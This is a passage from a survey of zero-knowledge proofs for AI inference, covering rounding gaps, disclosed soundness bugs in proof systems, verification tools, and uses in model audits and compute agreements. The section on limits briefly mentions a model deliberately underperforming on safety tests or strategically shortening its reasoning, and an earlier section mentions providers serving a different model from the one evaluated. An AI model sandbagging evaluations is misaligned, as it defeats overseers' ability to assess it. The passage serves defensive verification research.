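FlashProve-Next still uses exact field arithmetic to check the error bounds. In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, presented an interactive proof in which the prover and the verifier both round. It compares a claimed output y with the exact output C(x) of a circuit over the complex numbers, using two thresholds:

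- If y is within Δ₀ of C(x), the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If y is more than Δ away, the verifier rejects any prover with high probability.

Between the thresholds, the protocol promises nothing. Unlike proofs of an integer model, it makes a direct claim about the result without rounding.

The protocol is a version of GKR and builds on an approximate sum-check by Bitan and colleagues. In a field, a false claim passes the check only if a non-zero polynomial is zero at a random point. With approximate checks, the polynomial's value at that point only has to be small, and a cheating prover could try to shrink its error in every round.

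Das and colleagues limit this by choosing the random points from N evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. If a polynomial of degree D has maximum absolute value M on the circle, its absolute value at a randomly chosen point is below αM with probability at most D(α^(1/D) + 1/N). For D = 2, α = 10^−8 and a large N, this is about 0.02%. They then set the verifier's tolerance low enough that an error above Δ would almost certainly still be detectable after the last round.

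This requires extremely precise numbers. A layer with about a million gates takes 60 rounds, and with the values above, the analysis allows the error to shrink by a factor of up to 1.8 billion, or about 31 bits, per round. So for one layer, Δ₀ would have to be about 1,850 bits finer than Δ, whereas BF16 has eight significant bits. The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A sharper analysis might reduce it, but the present protocol cannot certify the output of an ordinary GPU.

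The other requirements are moderate in theory. The prover can compute its messages in O(S log S) operations for a circuit with S gates, and the verifier's work grows mainly with the length of the input. But in the zero-knowledge version, communication grows almost linearly with the length of the secret data, which for a language model includes all its weights.

### When rounding makes a certificate false

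Rounding also matters for proofs about a model's general behaviour, such as its robustness to small changes in the input. Fairness certificates can similarly cover changes to a sensitive attribute such as gender. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model is fair while keeping the model secret.

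The algorithms behind such certificates usually assume exact real numbers. Suppose a certificate holds only if the sum 0.26 − 0.13 − 0.14 is positive. The sum is −0.01, so the model fails. If each term is rounded to one decimal place, the sum becomes 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the model passes. A zero-knowledge proof of the rounded calculation would be valid even though the certificate is false.

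In *Azkaban*, Sankha Das, Teodora Baluta and colleagues (2026) found that earlier protocols had overlooked this gap. Their system replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain the exact value. Here the intervals could be [0.2, 0.3], [0.1, 0.2] and [0.1, 0.2]. The smallest possible result is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the system refuses the certificate. But wide intervals can also make it refuse a certificate to a model that should receive one.

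*Azkaban* computes such intervals over a finite field and supports dense and convolutional networks. It proves individual fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier protocol and handles much larger models. Baluta and colleagues describe it as the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) had already used zk-SNARKs for this purpose, but with a probabilistic method.

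A sound certificate for a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the floating-point version a company runs. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how an attacker can exploit floating-point errors in networks that have passed formal verification.

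## How a proof system can accept a false statement

Rounding can make a valid proof misleading even when the cryptography works. A verifier may also accept a proof of a false statement because of a mistake in the constraints, the setup or the hashing, or because a mathematical assumption is wrong.

### One constraint left out

The two-input neuron from the earlier sections has three constraints: w₁ · x₁ = m₁, w₂ · x₂ = m₂ and (m₁ + m₂)² = y. Suppose a programmer forgets the second. The company's software still computes m₂ = 2 · 1 = 2, so honest proofs of y = 25 pass and ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake. But no constraint links m₂ to w₂, so a dishonest company can set m₂ = 3 and prove the false claim that y = 36. The commitment to the weights does not prevent this, because the weights are still (1, 2).

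With the points 1 and 2 for the two remaining constraints, the false witness gives A(x) = 5x − 4, B(x) = 3x and C(x) = 33x − 30. Then

A(x)B(x) − C(x) = 15x² − 45x + 30 = 15(x − 1)(x − 2).

The target polynomial divides this exactly, with H(x) = 15. The cryptography has worked correctly, since the company does know values that satisfy the equations. Restoring the constraint fixes the circuit, although Groth16 then requires a new setup.

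In a real network, a missing range check can have the same effect. The earlier example divided 196 by 32, giving 196 = 32 · 6 + 4. Without the range check on the remainder, a quotient of 7 and a remainder of −28 would also pass, as would any other quotient with a matching remainder. The company could then choose the rescaled output freely. Xue and colleagues note that ezkl sends all its range checks through one shared component, so an error there could affect the whole circuit.

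### How common missing constraints are

*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 flaws in SNARK systems, mostly from blockchain projects. Of these, 99 were in circuits. Missing constraints accounted for 95 of those 99, or about two-thirds of all the flaws collected. Soundness was threatened by 124 flaws and zero knowledge by only three. Most of the reports came from security audits, so the figures partly reflect what auditors look for.

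The share also depends on what counts as a bug. *zkFuzz* (2025) argues that earlier definitions overlooked two kinds: constraints so strict that they reject honest proofs, and inputs that crash the honest program but still satisfy the constraints. Only the second kind lets a prover cheat, but together they made up nearly half of the real bugs in the paper's evaluation.

A serious recent case occurred in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. The circuit for its Orchard pool uses a loop to multiply a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. The constraints forced the loop to use the same point throughout but did not ensure that it was the correct point. According to advisory GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46 (2026) in the GitHub Advisory Database, a prover could have used this flaw to spend the same coins repeatedly. Adding a single copy constraint fixed it. The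 flaw was in an elliptic-curve component written for halo2, the proof library that ezkl and ZKML also use, not in the library's core.

The flaw had been live since May 2022. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one day after the model's release. Developers disabled Orchard payments three days later and restored them with a corrected circuit on 3 June. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw, but no cryptographic test can confirm this, because zero knowledge makes forged payments look like honest ones. Zcash counts the coins that enter and leave each pool, which limits how many counterfeits could have left Orchard. An auditor who found a missing constraint in a model's circuit would also be unable to tell whether old proofs were forged, and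 would have no coin count to limit how many could be.

### Errors in the setup

Zcash had an earlier flaw in its trusted setup. It first used Ben-Sasson and colleagues' optimised version of Pinocchio, whose setup also published α-copies for the public variables. Honest provers didn't need these, but a cheating prover could use them to turn a proof of one statement into a proof of another. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018. Zcash switched to Groth16 with a new setup that October and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. ZKV's *Security Vulnerabilities in ZK* traces it to the setup in the original paper, so programmers who followed the paper would have reproduced it.

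Two incidents in early 2026 had a simpler cause, a skipped setup step. The tool snarkjs begins the circuit-specific part of a Groth16 setup with the same placeholder for γ and δ, the secrets that separate the user's part of the equation from the prover's. The first participant in the ceremony then randomises δ. The developers of Veil, a payment-privacy service, and Foom, a lottery, deployed their verifiers without randomising δ. Because γ and δ were equal, a prover could cancel out any false public value, so anyone could forge proofs without a witness.

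An attacker took all 2.9 ether (about $5,000) from Veil's pool. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* reports that well-meaning hackers, including a zkSecurity employee, then removed about $1.4 million from Foom before a thief could. Rekt News' *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) puts the sum at $2.26 million and calls it a loss. zkSecurity describes the two cases as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Completing the ceremony prevents the problem, and anyone can detect it by comparing two values in the public verification key. Auditors could still miss it because developers often ask them to review the circuit but not the deployment.

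A sound proof can also be attached to the wrong data. In June 2026, a thief took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, an abandoned blockchain service. According to Halborn, a security company, the transactions covered by the proof were not necessarily the ones the service carried out. The developers no longer controlled the code, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown*. A company that sells model outputs could make a similar mistake by checking a proof for one answer and displaying another. To prevent this, the user's software should take x and y from the conversation, not from the proof file.

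### Values missing from the hash

If a value appears in the verifier's equations but is not an input to the hash that produces the challenges, the prover can compute the challenges before choosing the value. In sum-check, the verifier's last equation is linear in the claimed total, so the prover can easily find a false total that satisfies it.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Two of them matter for neural networks, because Jolt Atlas is adapted from Jolt and JSTprove runs on Expander. OtterSec examined Jolt and Expander but not these two machine-learning tools. The developers had fixed all six systems by March 2026, each with one or two lines of code.

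OtterSec gives several reasons why independent teams made the same error. Research papers usually describe a live exchange, in which the verifier already holds the statement, and leave the hashing to programmers. In a system with many modules, each may rely on another to hash a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to skip values that seem safe to omit. Tests with an honest prover never expose the omission.

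A safer design passes every message through a channel that hashes it automatically. Public inputs do not travel through this channel, so developers must add them separately. Binius64 used such a channel but omitted the public inputs. In *Short Paper: The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe a related error in which a pairing-based verifier computed its final challenge incorrectly.

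### A circuit that predicts its own challenge

Even correct hashing has a theoretical weakness. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that a standard proof system based on GKR can accept a false statement, whichever real hash function it uses. Their attack needs a specially built circuit that computes the hash function, so it can work out in advance which point the verifier will check and produce a wrong output that passes the check.

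They can also rewrite any circuit so that it has this weakness but still computes the same function, so testing its outputs would not reveal the change. Earlier attacks of this kind required contrived protocols, but this one uses a standard protocol and only the circuit is contrived. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks.

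In machine learning, the risk depends mainly on who chooses the circuit. A neural network normally has no reason to compute a hash function, and a user who knows the architecture can generate the circuit with a trusted compiler. The risk is greater if the company supplies its own circuit or keeps the architecture secret. Someone independent then has to inspect the circuit's structure, because checking its results is not enough.

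One possible defence is to use a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute, but recursion needs one that can be computed with few constraints. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) are working on a different remedy, a modified way of deriving challenges that would remain secure with a real hash function.

### Quantum computers and unproven conjectures

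A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, which would let it recover the destroyed setup secrets of Pinocchio or Groth16 from the published parameters and forge a proof of any statement. An old proof would remain good evidence if the auditor could show that it was made before such computers existed. A quantum computer could not extract a company's weights from old Groth16 proofs, because their blinding hides the witness even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

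Hash-based systems have no secrets of this kind. The best quantum attacks known reduce the work of inverting a 256-bit hash from about 2^256 steps to 2^128, and using longer hashes can offset this reduction.

The security of hash-based proofs also depends on a question about error-correcting codes. The prover encodes its data as a longer list, using a code in which any two valid lists differ in most positions. The verifier then reads a few random positions to test whether the prover's list is close to a valid one. If the list is four times as long as the data, proven results give about one bit of security for each position read, but many designers relied on a conjecture that each position gives two. To reach 100 bits, the verifier would read 50 positions under the conjecture and 100 under the proven bound.

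In November 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest versions of this conjecture in *On Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. Their result does not break any deployed system, but designers who had assumed the full two bits lost the justification for their claimed security level. Reading more positions to restore that level makes proofs longer.

### Tools that look for bugs

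Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, tested six automatic tools on 70 real bugs in Circom, a language for writing circuits. They first gave the tools only the faulty part of each circuit, then the whole project if it still compiled. The table counts a bug as found if at least one tool reported it:

| Cause | Found in isolated circuits | Found in whole projects |
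|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on inputs | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Program logic wrongly translated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a component | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value computed but never constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Flawed circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Errors in field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Other | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 32 of 70 | 11 of 56 |

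The forgotten constraint in the neuron belongs in the fourth row. Most tools search for circuits that allow two different outputs for the same input, which catches this kind of mistake. They cannot detect a circuit whose only allowed output is wrong. On large projects, the tools often exceeded the ten-minute time limit or failed. Most of them also work only with Circom, whereas ezkl and ZKML produce halo2 circuits.

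Another method is to tamper with a witness and check whether the constraints still accept it. Researchers have used it on zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), the kind of proof system used in the proposal for auditing frontier training. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) found eleven bugs in three of the six zkVMs it tested. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) aimed its tests at unusual cases such as division by zero. Its tool detected 25 of 37 known bugs, compared with five for the best earlier tool, and found 14 new ones, which the developers have since fixed. Some of these bugs made honest proofs fail instead of letting false ones pass.

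### Machine-checked proofs and the code that runs

Testing can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. *ArkLib* describes a library for proving the security of SNARKs in the proof assistant Lean. The library covers sum-check, polynomial commitments, several hash-based protocols and the method of replacing the verifier's questions with hashes. Researchers can reuse these proofs when verifying a new system.

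Succinct has verified a complete protocol, VEIL, which adds zero knowledge to hash-based sum-check proof systems. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues report in *VEIL* that Claude wrote most of the Lean material under human supervision. The theorems cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They model a cheating prover as a set of functions, each receiving only the challenges the prover has already seen. This makes the order of the messages explicit, so a reader can check that the prover commits to a value before seeing the relevant challenge.

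The theorems assume some properties of error-correcting codes, including the kind of closeness property behind the 2025 conjectures. They also concern the interactive protocol, so they don't rule out a program that omits a public input from the hash. Dalal and colleagues warn that people must check whether the Lean statements match the paper and any implementation.

Connecting such theorems to running code is difficult because many production provers are written in Rust. Tools can translate Rust into Lean, but Kolozyan and colleagues note that these tools support only part of Rust and often cannot handle highly optimised cryptographic code. Developers also have to trust the translation. To establish soundness, they need to verify the constraints, the proof system and the verifier.

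As of July 2026, no zkVM had a proof that covered all of these parts. The most common proofs show that the constraints match the processor's instructions. For one system, OpenVM, these proofs assume that the lookup argument connecting its components is sound. Researchers proved that the verifier of another system, ZKsync Era, matches its specification, but nobody had proved that the specification was sound. FlashProve avoids part of this problem because its slower verifier is a Lean program with a soundness proof.

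Updates to a zkVM can also make a proof about its code obsolete. Some zkVMs have several releases a year, and several published verification projects cover code that developers have since replaced. RISC Zero's developers therefore include an automatic checker in their regular software tests. It checks that the constraints allow only one result for each input, which is a narrower guarantee than full correctness.

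## Uses in evaluation, audit and AI agreements

If the circuit, the setup and the verifier are free of such errors, a valid proof shows that an output came from a committed set of weights. An auditor usually wants to know more about those weights, such as how they performed on a safety test or how much computation was used to train them. Most proposed uses therefore combine the proof with a second piece of evidence about the same commitment.

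### The evaluated model and the served model

A company could have an outside laboratory test one model and then serve its customers another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for everyone else.

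To rule this out, the company proves its test answers against the commitment c and later proves the answer it gives a customer against the same c. A customer who receives a proof for a different commitment knows that the test results do not apply. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, calls this use technically tractable and commercially useful. Such proofs would also help a company detect insider tampering with its model.

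However, the weights are only part of what a customer uses. A laboratory might test a model whose hidden instructions tell it to refuse dangerous requests, and the company could later drop those instructions while serving the same weights. FlashProve-Next therefore also commits to hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random token choices and that its proof remains valid if the company cuts a reply short. A customer could receive "this drug is safe" with a valid proof when the model's full reply was "this drug is safe in small doses".

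### Benchmark scores for private models

When a developer keeps a model secret, outsiders normally have to take its benchmark results on trust. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed attaching proofs to such results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*. zkCNN had already proved the accuracy of image classifiers, but South and colleagues wanted a method for any kind of model. Their method works as follows:

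1. The developer converts the model to the ONNX format, and the toolkit ezkl compiles it into a circuit.
2. The developer runs the model on the test set and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. ezkl proves each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the secret weights.
4. The developer publishes the score with the proofs, so anyone can check them and count the correct answers.
5. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove it against the same hash.

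If users choose their challenges at random, a provider that substitutes another model for 5% of requests has a 0.6% chance of going undetected after 100 challenges.

South and colleagues tried the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits, on simpler models such as random forests, on part of an image generator, and on small language models. For the digit networks, the complete package was under 100 megabytes. The language models needed a separate proof for every token.

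Larger evaluations now look possible. At FlashProve's batched rate, proving a model's runs on 10,000 short test questions would take about 26 GPU-hours. But the proofs would fill 188 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about 47 hours.

The developer also has to decide how much to publish. If it publishes all the model's outputs, outsiders can calculate other statistics, and might find that a face recognition system with high overall accuracy does much worse on some groups. Competitors could also use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead use a further circuit to count the correct answers in secret and reveal only the score, but then outsiders can't look for differences between groups.

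A proved score still needs interpretation. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, the proof confirms the 90% score, but the margin of error is still about four percentage points. The developer may also have trained the model on the test questions, or tested twenty models and published only the best result. Choosing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights, as in *zkLLMPoT*, reduces both of these problems.

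The developer must see those questions to generate the proof, so this method does not suit tests that must stay secret, such as questions about classified material. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes work by the organisation OpenMined on audits in which the developer does not share the model and the auditor does not share the test. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof cannot support such an audit, because the prover needs both the model and the test.

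### Scores from a reward model

A reward model scores another model's answers. Developers use these scores to train language models towards answers that people prefer. The scores can also decide payments, for example on a marketplace where workers submit answers and a separate company rates them. A worker with a low score cannot tell whether the company used a cheaper model or rated somebody else's answer.

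Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, show that an ordinary inference proof may not settle such a dispute. They generated proofs for two very small models, then changed the information attached to the proofs. The proofs still passed verification after six kinds of change, including a different request number, a different model commitment and the reuse of an old result, because the proved statement did not include these details. VRMaaS makes the verifier check them all. In tests on reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, it rejected all 13 kinds of tampering and accepted the genuine proofs.

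Generating a proof took 50 to 206 seconds on one A100 GPU, and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. In the slowest case, linking the computation to the committed weights took three-quarters of the time. A marketplace could show a provisional score immediately and pay the worker once the proof passes.

The proof covers an integer version of the reward model. This version ranked two answers in the same order as the original in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons, with less agreement on longer texts.

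A more serious gap is that the proof begins after software has converted the text into numbers, and it does not show that those numbers came from the text named in the request. A provider that does the conversion itself could therefore rate a different text. Auditors also see some values computed from the secret weights.

Liao and colleagues do not claim that a reward model with valid proofs is fair, well trained or hard to exploit. The proofs also would not show that a developer who bought the scores used them in training.

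### Training under a compute limit

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They noted that such a protocol could also verify the amount of computation. The June 2026 proposal for auditing frontier pre-training would prove that amount with a running total.

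An auditor needs more than the total for one run to enforce a limit on training computation. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a company proves that a run used 6 × 10^25. If the starting weights came from an earlier, undeclared run of the same size, the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The auditor must therefore check that the starting weights were random or came from another declared run, and add up the totals for the linked runs. The company could also train on text written by a larger model, which would transfer some of that model's abilities without adding its computation to the total.

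Training computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each task. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and this threshold does not count computation after training.

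Runs on chips that the company never declared are the hardest gap to close, because a proof about one data centre gives no information about another. Researchers at the AViD workshop therefore discussed power sensors, which reveal roughly what kind of work a data centre is doing, and proofs that chips have erased their memory, which would leave less room for hidden work.

Calls in 2026 to pace AI development have increased interest in such checks. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down collectively, but competition makes slowing down alone unattractive for any company or country. Each would want evidence that the others were keeping an agreement. Anthropic lists checking compliance with pacing requirements among the possible uses of provable inference. For example, if an agreement let companies serve existing models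 but not train new ones, inference proofs could help account for the work they declared.

### Limits that a faster prover would not remove

A proof of inference can be valid whether the model gave dangerous instructions or refused to. Certificates of fairness or robustness give more information about behaviour, but only for the property and inputs they cover. Proofs would also be valid for a model that deliberately performs badly on a safety test, since it did give those answers. Song lists a related case that FlashProve-Next does not prevent, in which a model strategically shortens its reasoning.

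Proofs also cannot show that data are genuine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes the integrity of a computation from the integrity of its data. A system can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, a proof of training can show that a company used the dataset it committed to, but not that the labels were correct or that the company had the licences it listed.

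A proof also does not establish how the company first produced an answer. The company could draft the text with a model that needs less compute, then run the committed model over it once to create the record for the proof. If the committed model's rule allowed every token, the proof would pass. Song accepts this because it resembles speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up language models.

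Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof does not hide what the outputs reveal. The two-input neuron from the earlier sections computes y = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². A user who sends the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) gets back 1, 4 and 9, and can work out that the weights are (1, 2) or (−1, −2), which always give the same outputs. The proofs help the user do this by guaranteeing that the outputs are exact. Large networks are much harder to reconstruct, but a competitor can still train a copy on their outputs.

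Without zero knowledge, the proofs add to the leak. Solberg estimates that *Sable*'s would expose a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

### Alternatives to a full proof

Other methods need less computation but require more trust or reveal more of the model:

| Method | What the checker relies on | Additional work | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions, a correct circuit and a correct verifier | 70–95 times prefill (FlashProve) | Only the provider |
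| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, its keys and physical security | No separate proof | Only the provider |
| Re-execution with a referee | At least one honest server | At least one more run | Every server that runs the model |
| Activation fingerprints | The checker's own copy of the model | The checker reruns the model | Provider and checker |
| Sampled openings | Cheating that changes many intermediate values | 5.8 milliseconds to commit (Llama 2, 7 billion) | The checker sees the sampled weights |

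*Trusted hardware* runs the model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a record of the loaded code and weights. Someone who extracts the signing keys can forge such records, and current designs offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that these designs are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Tinfoil (2026), which runs a commercial service for other models, reports that its customers can check on every request that it is serving a specific, unaltered set of weights.

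*Re-execution* compares the answers of two servers that run the same model. If they differ, a referee asks both servers for their intermediate result halfway through the computation. If these results match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this twenty times narrows a million steps down to one, which the referee recomputes. The method requires both servers to round in exactly the same way, and a company with a secret model would have to give its weights to an independent server. For reward models, Liao and colleagues suggest that users accept scores by default and demand a zero-knowledge proof only in a dispute.

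*Activation fingerprints* are short summaries of a model's intermediate values. The checker reruns the model and tests whether its own values match the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. But the checker needs the weights and the full prompt, which customers of a closed service do not have. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems considers fingerprints too easy to fool and thinks zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for production. It offers CommitLLM, a system for open models, as a compromise.

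*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* combines fingerprints of the model's final scores with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read. In February 2026, this method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method for one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. FlashProve may since have closed much of that gap.

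### Opening a random path

*Sampled openings* avoid a full proof by revealing a small part of the computation. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to the weights and every intermediate value with Merkle trees. The verifier picks a random output value, and the provider reveals it along with the input values and weights that produced it. The verifier recomputes that step, then picks one of those input values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the user's prompt.

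Checking isolated values would be less effective, because two models often differ little in their early layers. A random check there would probably pass even if the final answer were wrong.

On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof on the same machine. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

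The guarantee is much weaker. In the false claim y = 36 from the previous section, the company used m₂ = 3 instead of 2. The output check passes, since (3 + 3)² = 36. The verifier then follows either m₁ or m₂ and finds the error only if it follows m₂, so it catches the company half the time. In a layer of 4,096 values, one path would find a single false value with probability 1 in 4,096. Finding it half the time would take about 2,840 paths, or nearly ten gigabytes of proofs.

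Anchuri and colleagues argue that running a substantially different model changes far more than one value. They compared two versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, along 176,100 paths, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 25 texts. The versions differed measurably on every path. Attempts to forge intermediate values for Llama 2 also failed on all of about 3.5 million paths, although stronger attacks may exist. The experiments used differently trained models, so they do not show how well the method would detect a more coarsely rounded copy of the same model.

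The protocol also reveals weights and activations, and it needs a live verifier because a provider that derived the path from a hash could keep trying until it got one that avoided its false values. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the checks along the path in zero knowledge, which would hide the weights and activations and still take much less work than proving the whole network.

### How close the proofs are to practical use

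The most cautious recent assessment is Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (10 September 2026), which covers 20 tools for governing AI models in use. It rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years, and trusted hardware as "near-term", or two to three years. Ansari found that Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered ways to report test results, but none signed the results cryptographically. The paper rates such signed evaluations as "requires R&D" too.

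Ansari's main objection to zero-knowledge proofs was that they took orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use. That assessment came out almost two months before FlashProve and drew on vendor documents from May. Anchuri and colleagues had judged in March that full proofs for large models still appeared infeasible. *AViD Workshop 2026*, which also predates Ansari's assessment, was more hopeful and described real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

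FlashProve weakens the objection about cost, but Anthropic has released only a prototype, not a service for customers. Developers of other recent provers also expect uses soon, mostly in checks after the fact. Liao and colleagues recommend theirs for delayed audits and payments, and Solberg intends *Sable* for auditors. The estimate of five to ten years now looks too pessimistic for audits of short exchanges, but it may still be realistic for proving every answer of a frontier model that works with long documents.

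Agreements between states require stronger verification. Ansari judged none of the 20 tools adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that signed records from trusted hardware are probably not enough when an adversary controls the data centre, and says that outside measurements are likely to be harder to manipulate in some ways.
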